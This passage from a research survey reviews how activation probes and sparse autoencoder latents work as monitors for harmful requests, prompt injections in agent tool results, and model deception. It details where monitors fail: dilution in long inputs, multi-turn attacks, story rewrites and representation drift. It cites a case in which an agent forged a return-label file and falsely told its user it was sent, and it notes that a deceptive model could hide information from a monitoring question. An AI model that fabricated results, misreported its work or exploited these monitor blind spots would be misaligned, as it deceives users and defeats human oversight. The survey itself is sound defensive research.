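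Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned sentence patterns and trigger words. They had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into a request about bread. Probes that had been almost perfect on the originals recognised only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases tested. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

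When the team asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. Chat training also had little to do with the probes' failure, since probes on base models did about as badly. On AdvBench, for example, a probe detected 33.1% of harmful requests using the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 34.2% using the chat version.

Differences in the training data could explain why these results differ from the Google test. Smith and colleagues trained on harmless prompts that contained harmful text, so their probe could not rely on trigger words alone. They also removed the question-mark cue. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so a probe trained on it may have learned to associate questions with harm and then missed harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

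The Google test set was also fairly similar to its training set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that HarmBench and AdvBench prompts cluster tightly in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe's average accuracy on the two datasets was 71% when only the one being tested was left out of training, and 45% when both were. Training on HarmBench and testing on AdvBench, as Smith and colleagues did, may therefore be a weak test of how well a probe detects very different harmful requests.

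Fomin's full benchmark had 18 datasets of jailbreaks, planted instructions, other harmful requests and harmless text. He repeatedly trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912 in this test, compared with 0.996 in a conventional test with every dataset in the training data. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. Results varied even more between single datasets. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests.

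Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognised the source of a prompt would often know its label. To find latents that work this way, Fomin compared the weight $w_j$ that a classifier gives latent $j$ with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the latent is useful whichever dataset is left out. A latent with a value below 0.5 counts as a dataset shortcut, because it loses more than half its weight when one dataset is left out. Of the 50 most heavily weighted latents, 28% were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% with other cutoffs. Removing the Llama shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other latents carried much the same information. Removing suspicious latents is therefore unlikely to repair a probe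 whose training data allows such shortcuts.

### Latents on other tasks and under other shifts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested latents on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They read activations at the last token in Gemma 2 9B. For eight tasks, they changed the test data, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary linear probes generally did better than latent probes on the changed data.

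One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. The latent was not a spurious cue, but it responded to the English phrase and not to the French one. When the team had an AI model remove irrelevant latents from the probe, AUROC on the French sentences rose by only 0.024. Some latents represent a narrower concept than their labels suggest, which helps explain why spurious correlations were not the main reason latent probes failed to transfer.

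Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property: whether a question can be answered from the information available. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2, using questions about short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test. On similar questions, the best single sparse autoencoder latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%, but neither transferred reliably to other kinds of questions. At layer 31, both did well on equations with missing variables, but the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, and a few latents did better.

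Layer 20 had good latents for several of the new tasks, but the usual search on SQuAD did not select them. Using more latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on other tasks. The dictionary can therefore contain a latent that would work in deployment but that researchers cannot identify from the training data.

The result most favourable to latents comes from Bricken and colleagues. They translated their synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and also encoded them in base64, which represents text as letters and digits. On these prompts, a classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. However, the dictionary had a strong advantage because 90% of its training mixture was biology data. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

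The Anthropic classifiers also took each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. This suits latents but not raw activations, whose individual entries have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues gave raw activations a fairer equivalent, which learns where to look:

$$z = \sum_t a_t\,(v^{\top} x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^{\top}x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^{\top}x_s}}$$

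Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ measures the property. On 60 tasks, max-pooled latents beat last-token probes on raw activations 19.6% of the time. When the comparison also included this attention-pooled probe, the share fell to 8.7%.

OpenAI's Tillman and Mossing (2025) judge latents somewhat more favorably in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Their dictionary for GPT-4o had 512,000 latents and was trained at length on pretraining text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Max-pooled latents detected harassment and violence in familiar data better than raw activations did. But in two of four tests on a different kind of data, they transferred worse than a raw-activation probe with the same score on familiar data. The clearest failures came when the researchers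 trained on English and tested on other languages.

| Study | Text used to train the dictionary | Format of probe inputs | Shift | Latents compared with raw activations after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | pretraining text as user prompts, then chats | chat template | new datasets and jailbreaks | worse |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | pretraining text | short texts, mostly without a chat format | languages, names, harder examples | usually worse |
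| Heindrich and colleagues | pretraining text as user prompts | passages or statements with questions, equations | new kinds of question | mixed |
| Bricken and colleagues | mixture with extra biology data | human and assistant tags | translation and encoding | better |
| Tillman and Mossing | pretraining text, then chats | chat format | languages, single messages or conversations | worse in two of four tests |

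Training on chats does not guarantee that latents will transfer, as the Google and OpenAI results show. Format can also matter. Bricken and colleagues found that latents worked better when the classifier's inputs had the same human and assistant tags as the text used to train the model and dictionary. Whether latents or raw activations do better also depends on the model. In Fomin's test, raw activations did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838, but latents were more accurate on Gemma 3 27B, at 76.2% against 68.3%.

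### Scarce or unreliable labels

Dictionaries might still be useful when good labels are hard to get. A probe on a few latents is less able to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset or to reproduce labeling mistakes. Smith and colleagues noted that parallel work by Kantamneni's team showed such an advantage when labels were badly corrupted, and possibly when datasets were small.

The full set of experiments offers less support. Kantamneni and colleagues used as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. For small and unbalanced datasets, they simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding latent probes to those methods did not meaningfully improve results on average. Latents also did not help on average when the labels were noisy.

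CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, was an exception. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. But its accuracy across all sentences was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the undisputed ones. A latent like this is more useful for finding suspect labels than for replacing the probe.

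In a reply to the Google report, the researcher Sam Marks defended a different use, for cases where no available data separates the intended concept from a spurious one. For instance, if the correct answer in every training example is also what the human believes, labels cannot distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports people's beliefs. Researchers who can identify the unwanted concept among the latents could remove it without labelled examples. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put enough effort into collecting data. Marks acknowledged that a simpler method, deleting certain words, had also worked well on one of the main demonstrations.

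### Masked training and added instructions

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to fix the problem while training the dictionary. They replaced a random 30% of the tokens in web text with "..." before running the language model. This breaks up words that usually occur together, which should make the dictionary less likely to merge a general concept with a more specific one. On the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, latent probes improved by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but probes on raw activations still performed better. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, so it is unknown how much larger ones would benefit.

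Changing the prompt helps probes on raw activations too. Tillman and Mossing added a question about the property they wanted to detect, such as whether a passage contains violence, and probed the activation just before the model's answer. These probes transferred at least as well as ordinary ones in all four tests. The researchers suggest the question causes the model to gather relevant information at the last token, but warn that a deceptive model might recognise the question as a monitoring attempt and hide the information.

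David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such an instruction matters. They added different endings of similar length to users' prompts and tested probes on datasets left out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points on average. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference. The gains were similar on a Gemma model but small on a Qwen model whose probe already scored near the maximum. Naming the real categories helped mainly when the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, which is closer to how a working monitor operates.

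## Probes and dictionaries on long inputs and multi-turn conversations

Most of the harmful requests in these tests were short, so the harmful words made up a large share of each input. Deployed models also receive harmful requests buried in code repositories, and requests that turn harmful only after several messages. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with both kinds of input. Probes that did well on short attacks missed most of the long ones, largely because of how they combined the scores of individual tokens.

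### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. The team trained them on a middle layer's activations for about 3,200 prompts, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks and none were long.

| Test data | Similar data in training | Similar data used to set the threshold |
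|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts | yes | yes |
| Harmless questions about security | yes | no |
| Harmless conversations about security | yes | no |
| Harmless long coding prompts | no | no |
| Short attacks | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no |
| Long attacks | no | no |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no |

The team built harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by having Gemini recall public code repositories related to a short coding request, then placing the code before or after the request. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short-prompt training data. The published error rates are consistent with 231 long attacks in the final test, so one prompt would change a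 rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

The team set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They used no long prompts to set the thresholds, so a threshold could be wrong for long inputs even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

### Four ways to pool token scores

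A probe gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and then pools the scores into one. A mean probe weights every token equally, while an attention probe weights each token by $e^{q^\top y_j}$, where $y_j$ is the token's activation and $q$ is a learned vector. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest score, $\max_j s_j$.

A rolling window takes the weighted mean of every run of $w$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result. The team used windows of ten tokens:

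$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\, s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

In most of the team's probes, a small neural network transforms each activation before these steps, and the probe combines several sets of scores.

Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a pooled score above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of any other token.

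| Pooling | 200 harmful tokens among 1,000 | 200 harmful tokens among 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.999 |
| Attention | 4.00 | −0.97 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling window | 5 | 5 |

The harmful tokens make up only 0.02% of the long prompt, so they contribute almost nothing to the mean. Attention is only a limited remedy. To give the harmful tokens half the total weight, it must weight each one 4 times as heavily as another token in the short prompt, but about 4,500 times as heavily in the long one. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such a large ratio.

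Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 900,000 harmless tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.9} \approx 59\%$$

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1%. Keeping it at 1% for the long prompt would require a rate of at most about one false alarm per 90 million tokens. Real tokens are not independent, and false alarms probably cluster in certain passages, so the same rate per token would affect fewer prompts than calculated here.

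Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, take a sliding mean of scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single token with a misleadingly high score is less likely to flag a whole sequence. A long input still contains more windows than a short one, so it has more chances to cause a false alarm.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise between the mean and the maximum, in which each token's weight is proportional to $e^{s_j}$. In the example above, this weighting gives the long prompt a score of −0.51, which is much higher than the mean, but the probe would still miss the attack.

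### Missed attacks and false alarms

The results of Kramár and colleagues show both weaknesses.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
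| Probe trained with maximum pooling | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The paper introduces maximum pooling to reduce attention probes' false alarms on long inputs. In this table, however, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks.

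The two linear probes provide the clearest evidence that pooling caused the missed attacks. For the moving-average version, the team trained a linear probe with the mean, then at test time used the highest value of a running average in which each new token counts for half. Apart from a new threshold and a new choice among training runs, only the pooling differed. The share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, so individual activations still carried the signal that the mean had hidden. However, the false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 13.55%.

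Maximum pooling was also unstable. Doubling the number of separately scored maxima in the probe trained with it raised the false alarm rate on long prompts from 7.76% to 82.14%. When the team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, the results varied far more for probes with maximum pooling than for most others.

The rolling window gave a much better balance between missed attacks and false flags. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, designed a probe that performed about as well, missing 4.76% of long attacks and flagging 1.72% of harmless long prompts. However, the search had received feedback on some long prompts, so this is weaker evidence that a design chosen only on short text would transfer.

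Training on long prompts fixed the ordinary attention probe, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe did almost as well without the extra resources, with an overall weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts.

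Its advantage is specific to the change in length. On ordinary classification tasks with matching training and test data, the plain attention probe did slightly better. The results also depend on the threshold. When the team counted missed attacks one-fifth as heavily, the rolling-window probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and AlphaEvolve's probe missed 30.30%.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

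A probe takes very little extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, which accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model for a decision. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also do better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

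These gains are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the team compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the best cascade look slightly better than it is. A cascade also cannot help when the probe is confidently wrong. In the worked example, the mean for the long attack is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, so the system would not pass the attack to the language model.

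Some language models also struggle with long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.37% of short attacks but 55.41% of long ones. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, found a similar pattern in 15 language models built to detect harmful text. They placed harmful passages in Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while accuracy on harmless text changed little overall.

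In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of dilution by repeating the harmful passage to fill the same space, instead of adding harmless Wikipedia text. Detection fell from 85% to 68% with repetition and from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, but most of the loss comes from the harmful passage's shrinking share of the text.

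The team traced this dilution inside six of the models. As the filler grew, the share of the final token's attention that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. The language model itself therefore does some pooling, and a probe that reads only the last token is affected by any dilution that has already happened. Dividing the input into chunks and checking each one separately improved the six models' average performance by 22%.

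### Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks

Better pooling helped less in conversations. The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually become malicious. The study's harmless conversations cover similar subjects.

| Detector | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
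| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 4.92% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 13.51% | 19.67% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

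The rolling-window probe missed only 3.03% of long attacks but more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Training on long prompts did not solve this either. The moving-average probe caught almost all the attacks but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, so it may have reacted to security topics more than to malicious intent.

These rates are rough because they appear to be based on only 61 harmless conversations, so one conversation changes a rate by 1.6 points. All the conversations were synthetic, and real attackers may behave differently. The probes may simply have needed more examples, since the training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

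The known jailbreaks apply fixed changes to short attacks, such as adding a suffix. The mean probe missed 70.48% of these jailbreaks and the attention probe missed 2.40%, so pooling seems to matter here too. The extra text may dilute the mean, but the team did not test this explanation.

For the story rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro made each attack part of a narrative. This could have made the request harmless, so a rewrite counted only if an automated judge found the model's response at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The rolling-window probe still missed 42.46% of these attacks, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth.

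In a related experiment, Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten attempts, with feedback after each one. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently. Improving the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They also tested only users' inputs and did not test whether a probe could stop a harmful answer partway through.

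### When the representation changes

No pooling method can fix a probe if its direction comes to represent something else. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such changes in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The probe read only the "Yes" or "No" token, so no pooling was needed.

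If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin over a set of questions is

$$\sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^{\text{factual}}) - \phi(q, a^{\text{non-factual}})\right]$$

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall. The margin turned negative after a few messages in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. The team therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a more stable direction.

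Even the improved probe failed in longer role-play conversations. During a conversation about the model's consciousness, the margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about consciousness. The same happened in a conversation about chakras in which the model eventually called itself a god. The team had chosen the probe's layer partly by how well the probe performed in these conversations, which should have favoured a stable direction.

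Replaying a script from another model had a similar effect to holding the conversation with Gemma, while a passage clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation changes to fit the role the conversation gives the model. A probe used as a monitor could therefore pass a check on general-knowledge questions and still give reversed readings on the subject under discussion.

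The multi-turn errors in the Gemini study could come from a similar change, from pooling, or from too few training examples, and the results do not separate these causes. One way to separate them is to keep the token scores fixed and change only the pooling, as the two linear probes do. Another is to read the same answer token after different conversations, as in the factuality experiment.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tried to measure both problems in one detector. It compares a prompt's last-token activations with those of 50 harmless and 50 harmful reference prompts, and the 13 most similar references vote on the label. The AUROC on harmful content, averaged over two small chat models, changed as follows:

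| Test prompts | Reference prompts | Activations read | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 256 tokens | short | last token | 0.742 |
| over 1,000 tokens | short | last token | 0.554 |
| over 1,000 tokens | long | last token | 0.722 |
| over 1,000 tokens | long | every 256th token, mean of the two highest scores | 0.828 |

Most of the loss disappeared when the references were also long, which suggests that activations shift with length and that the short references no longer matched. Reading more positions brought a further gain, which Ronchetti attributes to less dilution. But the first, middle and last parts of the long prompts were about equally informative to a separate text-embedding model, so the harmful content was not confined to one small passage. The extra positions may have helped in some other way.

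The evidence that activations shift with length is also mixed. On a second task, detecting answers that a source passage does not support, the average activation for harmless long inputs differed greatly from the average for the short reference inputs. The difference was even larger for medium-length inputs, which length alone would not explain. The data came from six sources, so the subject and style probably changed as well.

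On this second task, reading more positions lowered the AUROC on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came at the end, so activations from earlier positions contained no information about it. Pooling over many positions helps only if the activations at those positions can contain the evidence.

Other information can still be decoded from a model's activations after distracting text. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of names and obligations, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the names. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its activations identified the right obligation with an accuracy about 20 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight.

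The team then used disagreement between the probe and the model's answer to predict errors. They froze the probes and changed the amount of distracting text, the kind of text or the vocabulary. In all six models tested, disagreement still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did. Its average advantage in AUROC was 0.12 under the original conditions and about 0.09 with a new amount of distracting text. These figures compare two methods, so they do not show how much the probe's accuracy changed.

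The standard task is also far smaller than a code repository, and its original obligations never change. When a later instruction replaced an obligation, as often happens in conversations, the probe did little better than guessing on the failures of one small model.

### Dictionaries beyond their training length

Dictionaries can also fail on text longer than their training sequences. An early test on GPT-2 small applied dictionaries trained on 128-token sequences of web text to 1,024-token sequences. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents looked normal up to token 128, then rose sharply. With the last layer's dictionary, the model's loss stayed low until about token 200. Dictionaries for early layers deteriorated much more.

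Activations were slightly smaller at later positions than at earlier ones, so unusual size does not explain the failure. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to its input at each position, and the dictionaries' training data did not include the vectors for positions after 128. This probably explains most of the error at the input layer, but the position vectors make up only a small part of the activations in later layers. Most newer models represent position differently, so dictionaries trained on them may not fail at the same point.

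A later test shows that changing the length can also distort the score. Delisle and Tan applied one published dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M to text sequences of three lengths.

| Sequence length in tokens | Share of variance in the main direction | Total variance unexplained | Variance unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
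| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The unexplained share grows fivefold by the usual measure but falls slightly outside the main direction. Cutting the same amount of text into longer sequences leaves fewer first tokens, and so fewer of the extreme activations that inflate the total score. This effect does not explain the GPT-2 failure, because that test excluded the first token and compared results position by position.

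Both tests use much shorter inputs than the Gemini study, and recent work has put more effort into new kinds of dictionary for long text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries in which each latent carries some of its strength from one token to the next, on its own timescale. They reconstruct activations about as well as standard dictionaries that use the same number of latents per token, so the added memory does not harm reconstruction. This result does not show that the dictionaries work beyond their training length.

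*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead trains dictionaries on the mean activation over a span of text, such as a whole turn. Averaging removes much of the detail about individual words and favours latents for broader properties of the text. It also reduces the training data from 266 million token activations to about 1.6 million averages. But like a mean-pooled probe, such a dictionary may miss a short instruction inside a long message.

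## Probes on the transcripts of tool-using agents

An attacker may plant a short instruction in a long email, web page or file that an agent reads through its tools. A probe on the agent's transcript must handle text from several sources and runs of dozens of steps. The correct label for a sentence may also depend on something that happened much earlier in the run.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of everyday tasks in which something pressures the agent to mislead its user. In one task, a user asked for help returning a cabinet and forwarding the return-label email to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. Its report looks normal, and only the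 earlier tool output shows that the report is false.

Labels for agent transcripts therefore need rules about time, and studies use different ones. *AgentDecept* treats the result of code an agent runs as known to the agent only from the next turn. Dong and colleagues label a turn positive if the latest tool result contains a planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, study agents that secretly pursue a second task. They label the first step that serves this task as positive, along with every step after it, including any harmless ones.

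### Instructions planted in tool results

Dong and colleagues tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in the AgentDojo environment. They combined four task suites, four sets of agent instructions and six styles of attack into 92 usable settings. They trained linear probes on eight of those settings, from the Slack and workspace suites. The strictest test used 16 settings in which the suite, the attack and the agent's instructions were all absent from the training settings.

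On this test, the probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Probes scored 0.979 on the smallest model and 0.977 on the largest. For GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters), a probe trained on one setting reached 0.944, and one trained on all eight reached 0.949. These scores are slightly optimistic because the team reported the layer that did best on the test itself, although neighbouring layers usually also carried the signal.

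The team ran further tests on Qwen3-8B:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, English runs | new suites, attacks and instructions | 0.975 |
| Chat model, English runs | the same test in Chinese | 0.940 |
| Chat model, Chinese runs | the same test in English | 0.953 |
| Chat model, English runs | two other agent benchmarks | 0.965 |
| Base model, same runs as plain text | new suites, attacks and instructions | 0.964 |

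The last row suggests that pretraining already supplies most of the signal. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B gave a similar result, 0.945. The team trained new probes on the base models' activations, so these scores show that the information is present before chat training. They don't show whether a probe fitted to a base model would work on the chat model.

The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on runs by other models. When the team fed those runs through Qwen3-8B, its probe did about as well as probes on the original models' activations. A planted instruction is visible in the transcript, so a second model can detect it by reading the transcript. This could allow a small open model to monitor a closed one.

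Detecting an instruction doesn't by itself stop an agent from obeying it. In the hardest settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, the team inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning on that turn and the next three. This reduced the attack success rate to 2.9%. Inserting the warning at every turn reduced it to 3.6%, but the agent then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the probe triggered the warning. A false alarm only adds some extra reasoning, so far more of them are acceptable than when a probe is used to halt the agent or alert a person.

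### What the injection probes respond to

A high score on new settings doesn't show what the probe detects. Dong and colleagues compared each probe with 128 possible explanations, such as "prompt-injection risk is present". For each explanation $c$, they inserted a question with two options at the start of the model's reasoning and read the probability of the option that affirmed $c$. If $\rho_c$ is the rank correlation between this probability and the probe's score, and $G_c$ is the AUROC of the probability as a detector of planted instructions, the explanation scores

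$$B_c = \sqrt{|\rho_c| \cdot \max(0,\ 2(G_c - 0.5))}$$

An explanation scores well only if it both tracks the probe and predicts the label. "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked between 3rd and 87th, depending on the model. For two of the Qwen models, the top-ranked explanation was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. Harmless tool outputs can also contain directives, such as installation steps in a code repository, so such a probe might flag them.

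Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that a probe's score can be misleading when the dataset is small. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, and added a malicious banner to one screenshot in each task. A linear probe distinguished steps with the banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but it had 107,520 input numbers per step and was trained on only 48 tasks.

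The team then put scrambled text of the same length in the same banner, at the same step. The probe separated scrambled banners from clean screens about as well as it separated malicious ones from clean screens. For malicious versus scrambled banners, the 95% interval for its AUROC included 0.5, so the probe may have detected the banner rather than the message. But with only 20 test pairs, it could have had a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

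Li and colleagues also planted instructions in page text and tool results. A classifier that used only four numbers about each step scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four was the increase in prompt length over the clean version of the same step, which reveals whether an instruction was planted and would be unavailable in a live system. The test can therefore be solved without reading the content, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on length, since they would have scored higher if they had used it fully.

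Dong and colleagues respond to this study directly. With few training examples, their Qwen3-8B probe also did much better on its training data than in new settings, but the gap narrowed as they added data. With a balanced set of 256 examples, the probe scored 0.909 on the strictest test. More data therefore seems to reduce the probe's reliance on cues specific to the training settings.

However, a cue that all the settings share wouldn't show up in the size of this gap. Kale and Vishwanath found such a cue in AgentDojo by comparing attacked runs with matched unattacked ones. Dong and colleagues seem to have taken their harmless examples from other turns of attacked runs, so the same cue may raise their scores. The result of 0.965 on two other benchmarks makes it less likely that a cue specific to AgentDojo explains everything, but it doesn't replace a matched comparison.

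### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than a planted instruction because a false statement is a lie only if the model has the correct information. Researchers usually test this by asking the model the same question in a neutral context. They also need examples of lies to train probes, and many use off-policy text, which the model under study did not write.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a common way to train deception probes. Researchers insert a factual statement as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They then train a probe on the reply's activations to tell the two cases apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. The team trained such probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets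 of replies the model generated itself.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper estimate because the team used the test results to choose the probes. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained information that probes trained with the standard recipe missed. However, the probes trained on the test dataset could also use shortcuts specific to each dataset.

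In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. Adding more facts is therefore unlikely to help much. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it fears and choose a probe to match, but an agent's operator may not know in advance which kind to look for.

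Tests on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models, show even larger failures. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on other data and tested them on four of its parts. These are the AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, next to those of a probe trained on half of each test dataset:

| Kind of lie | Linear probe, a fifth of the way through the layers | Linear probe, two-thirds of the way | Trained on the same kind of lie, two-thirds of the way |
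|---|---|---|---|
| Model misdescribes itself, for example as human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Model picks a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

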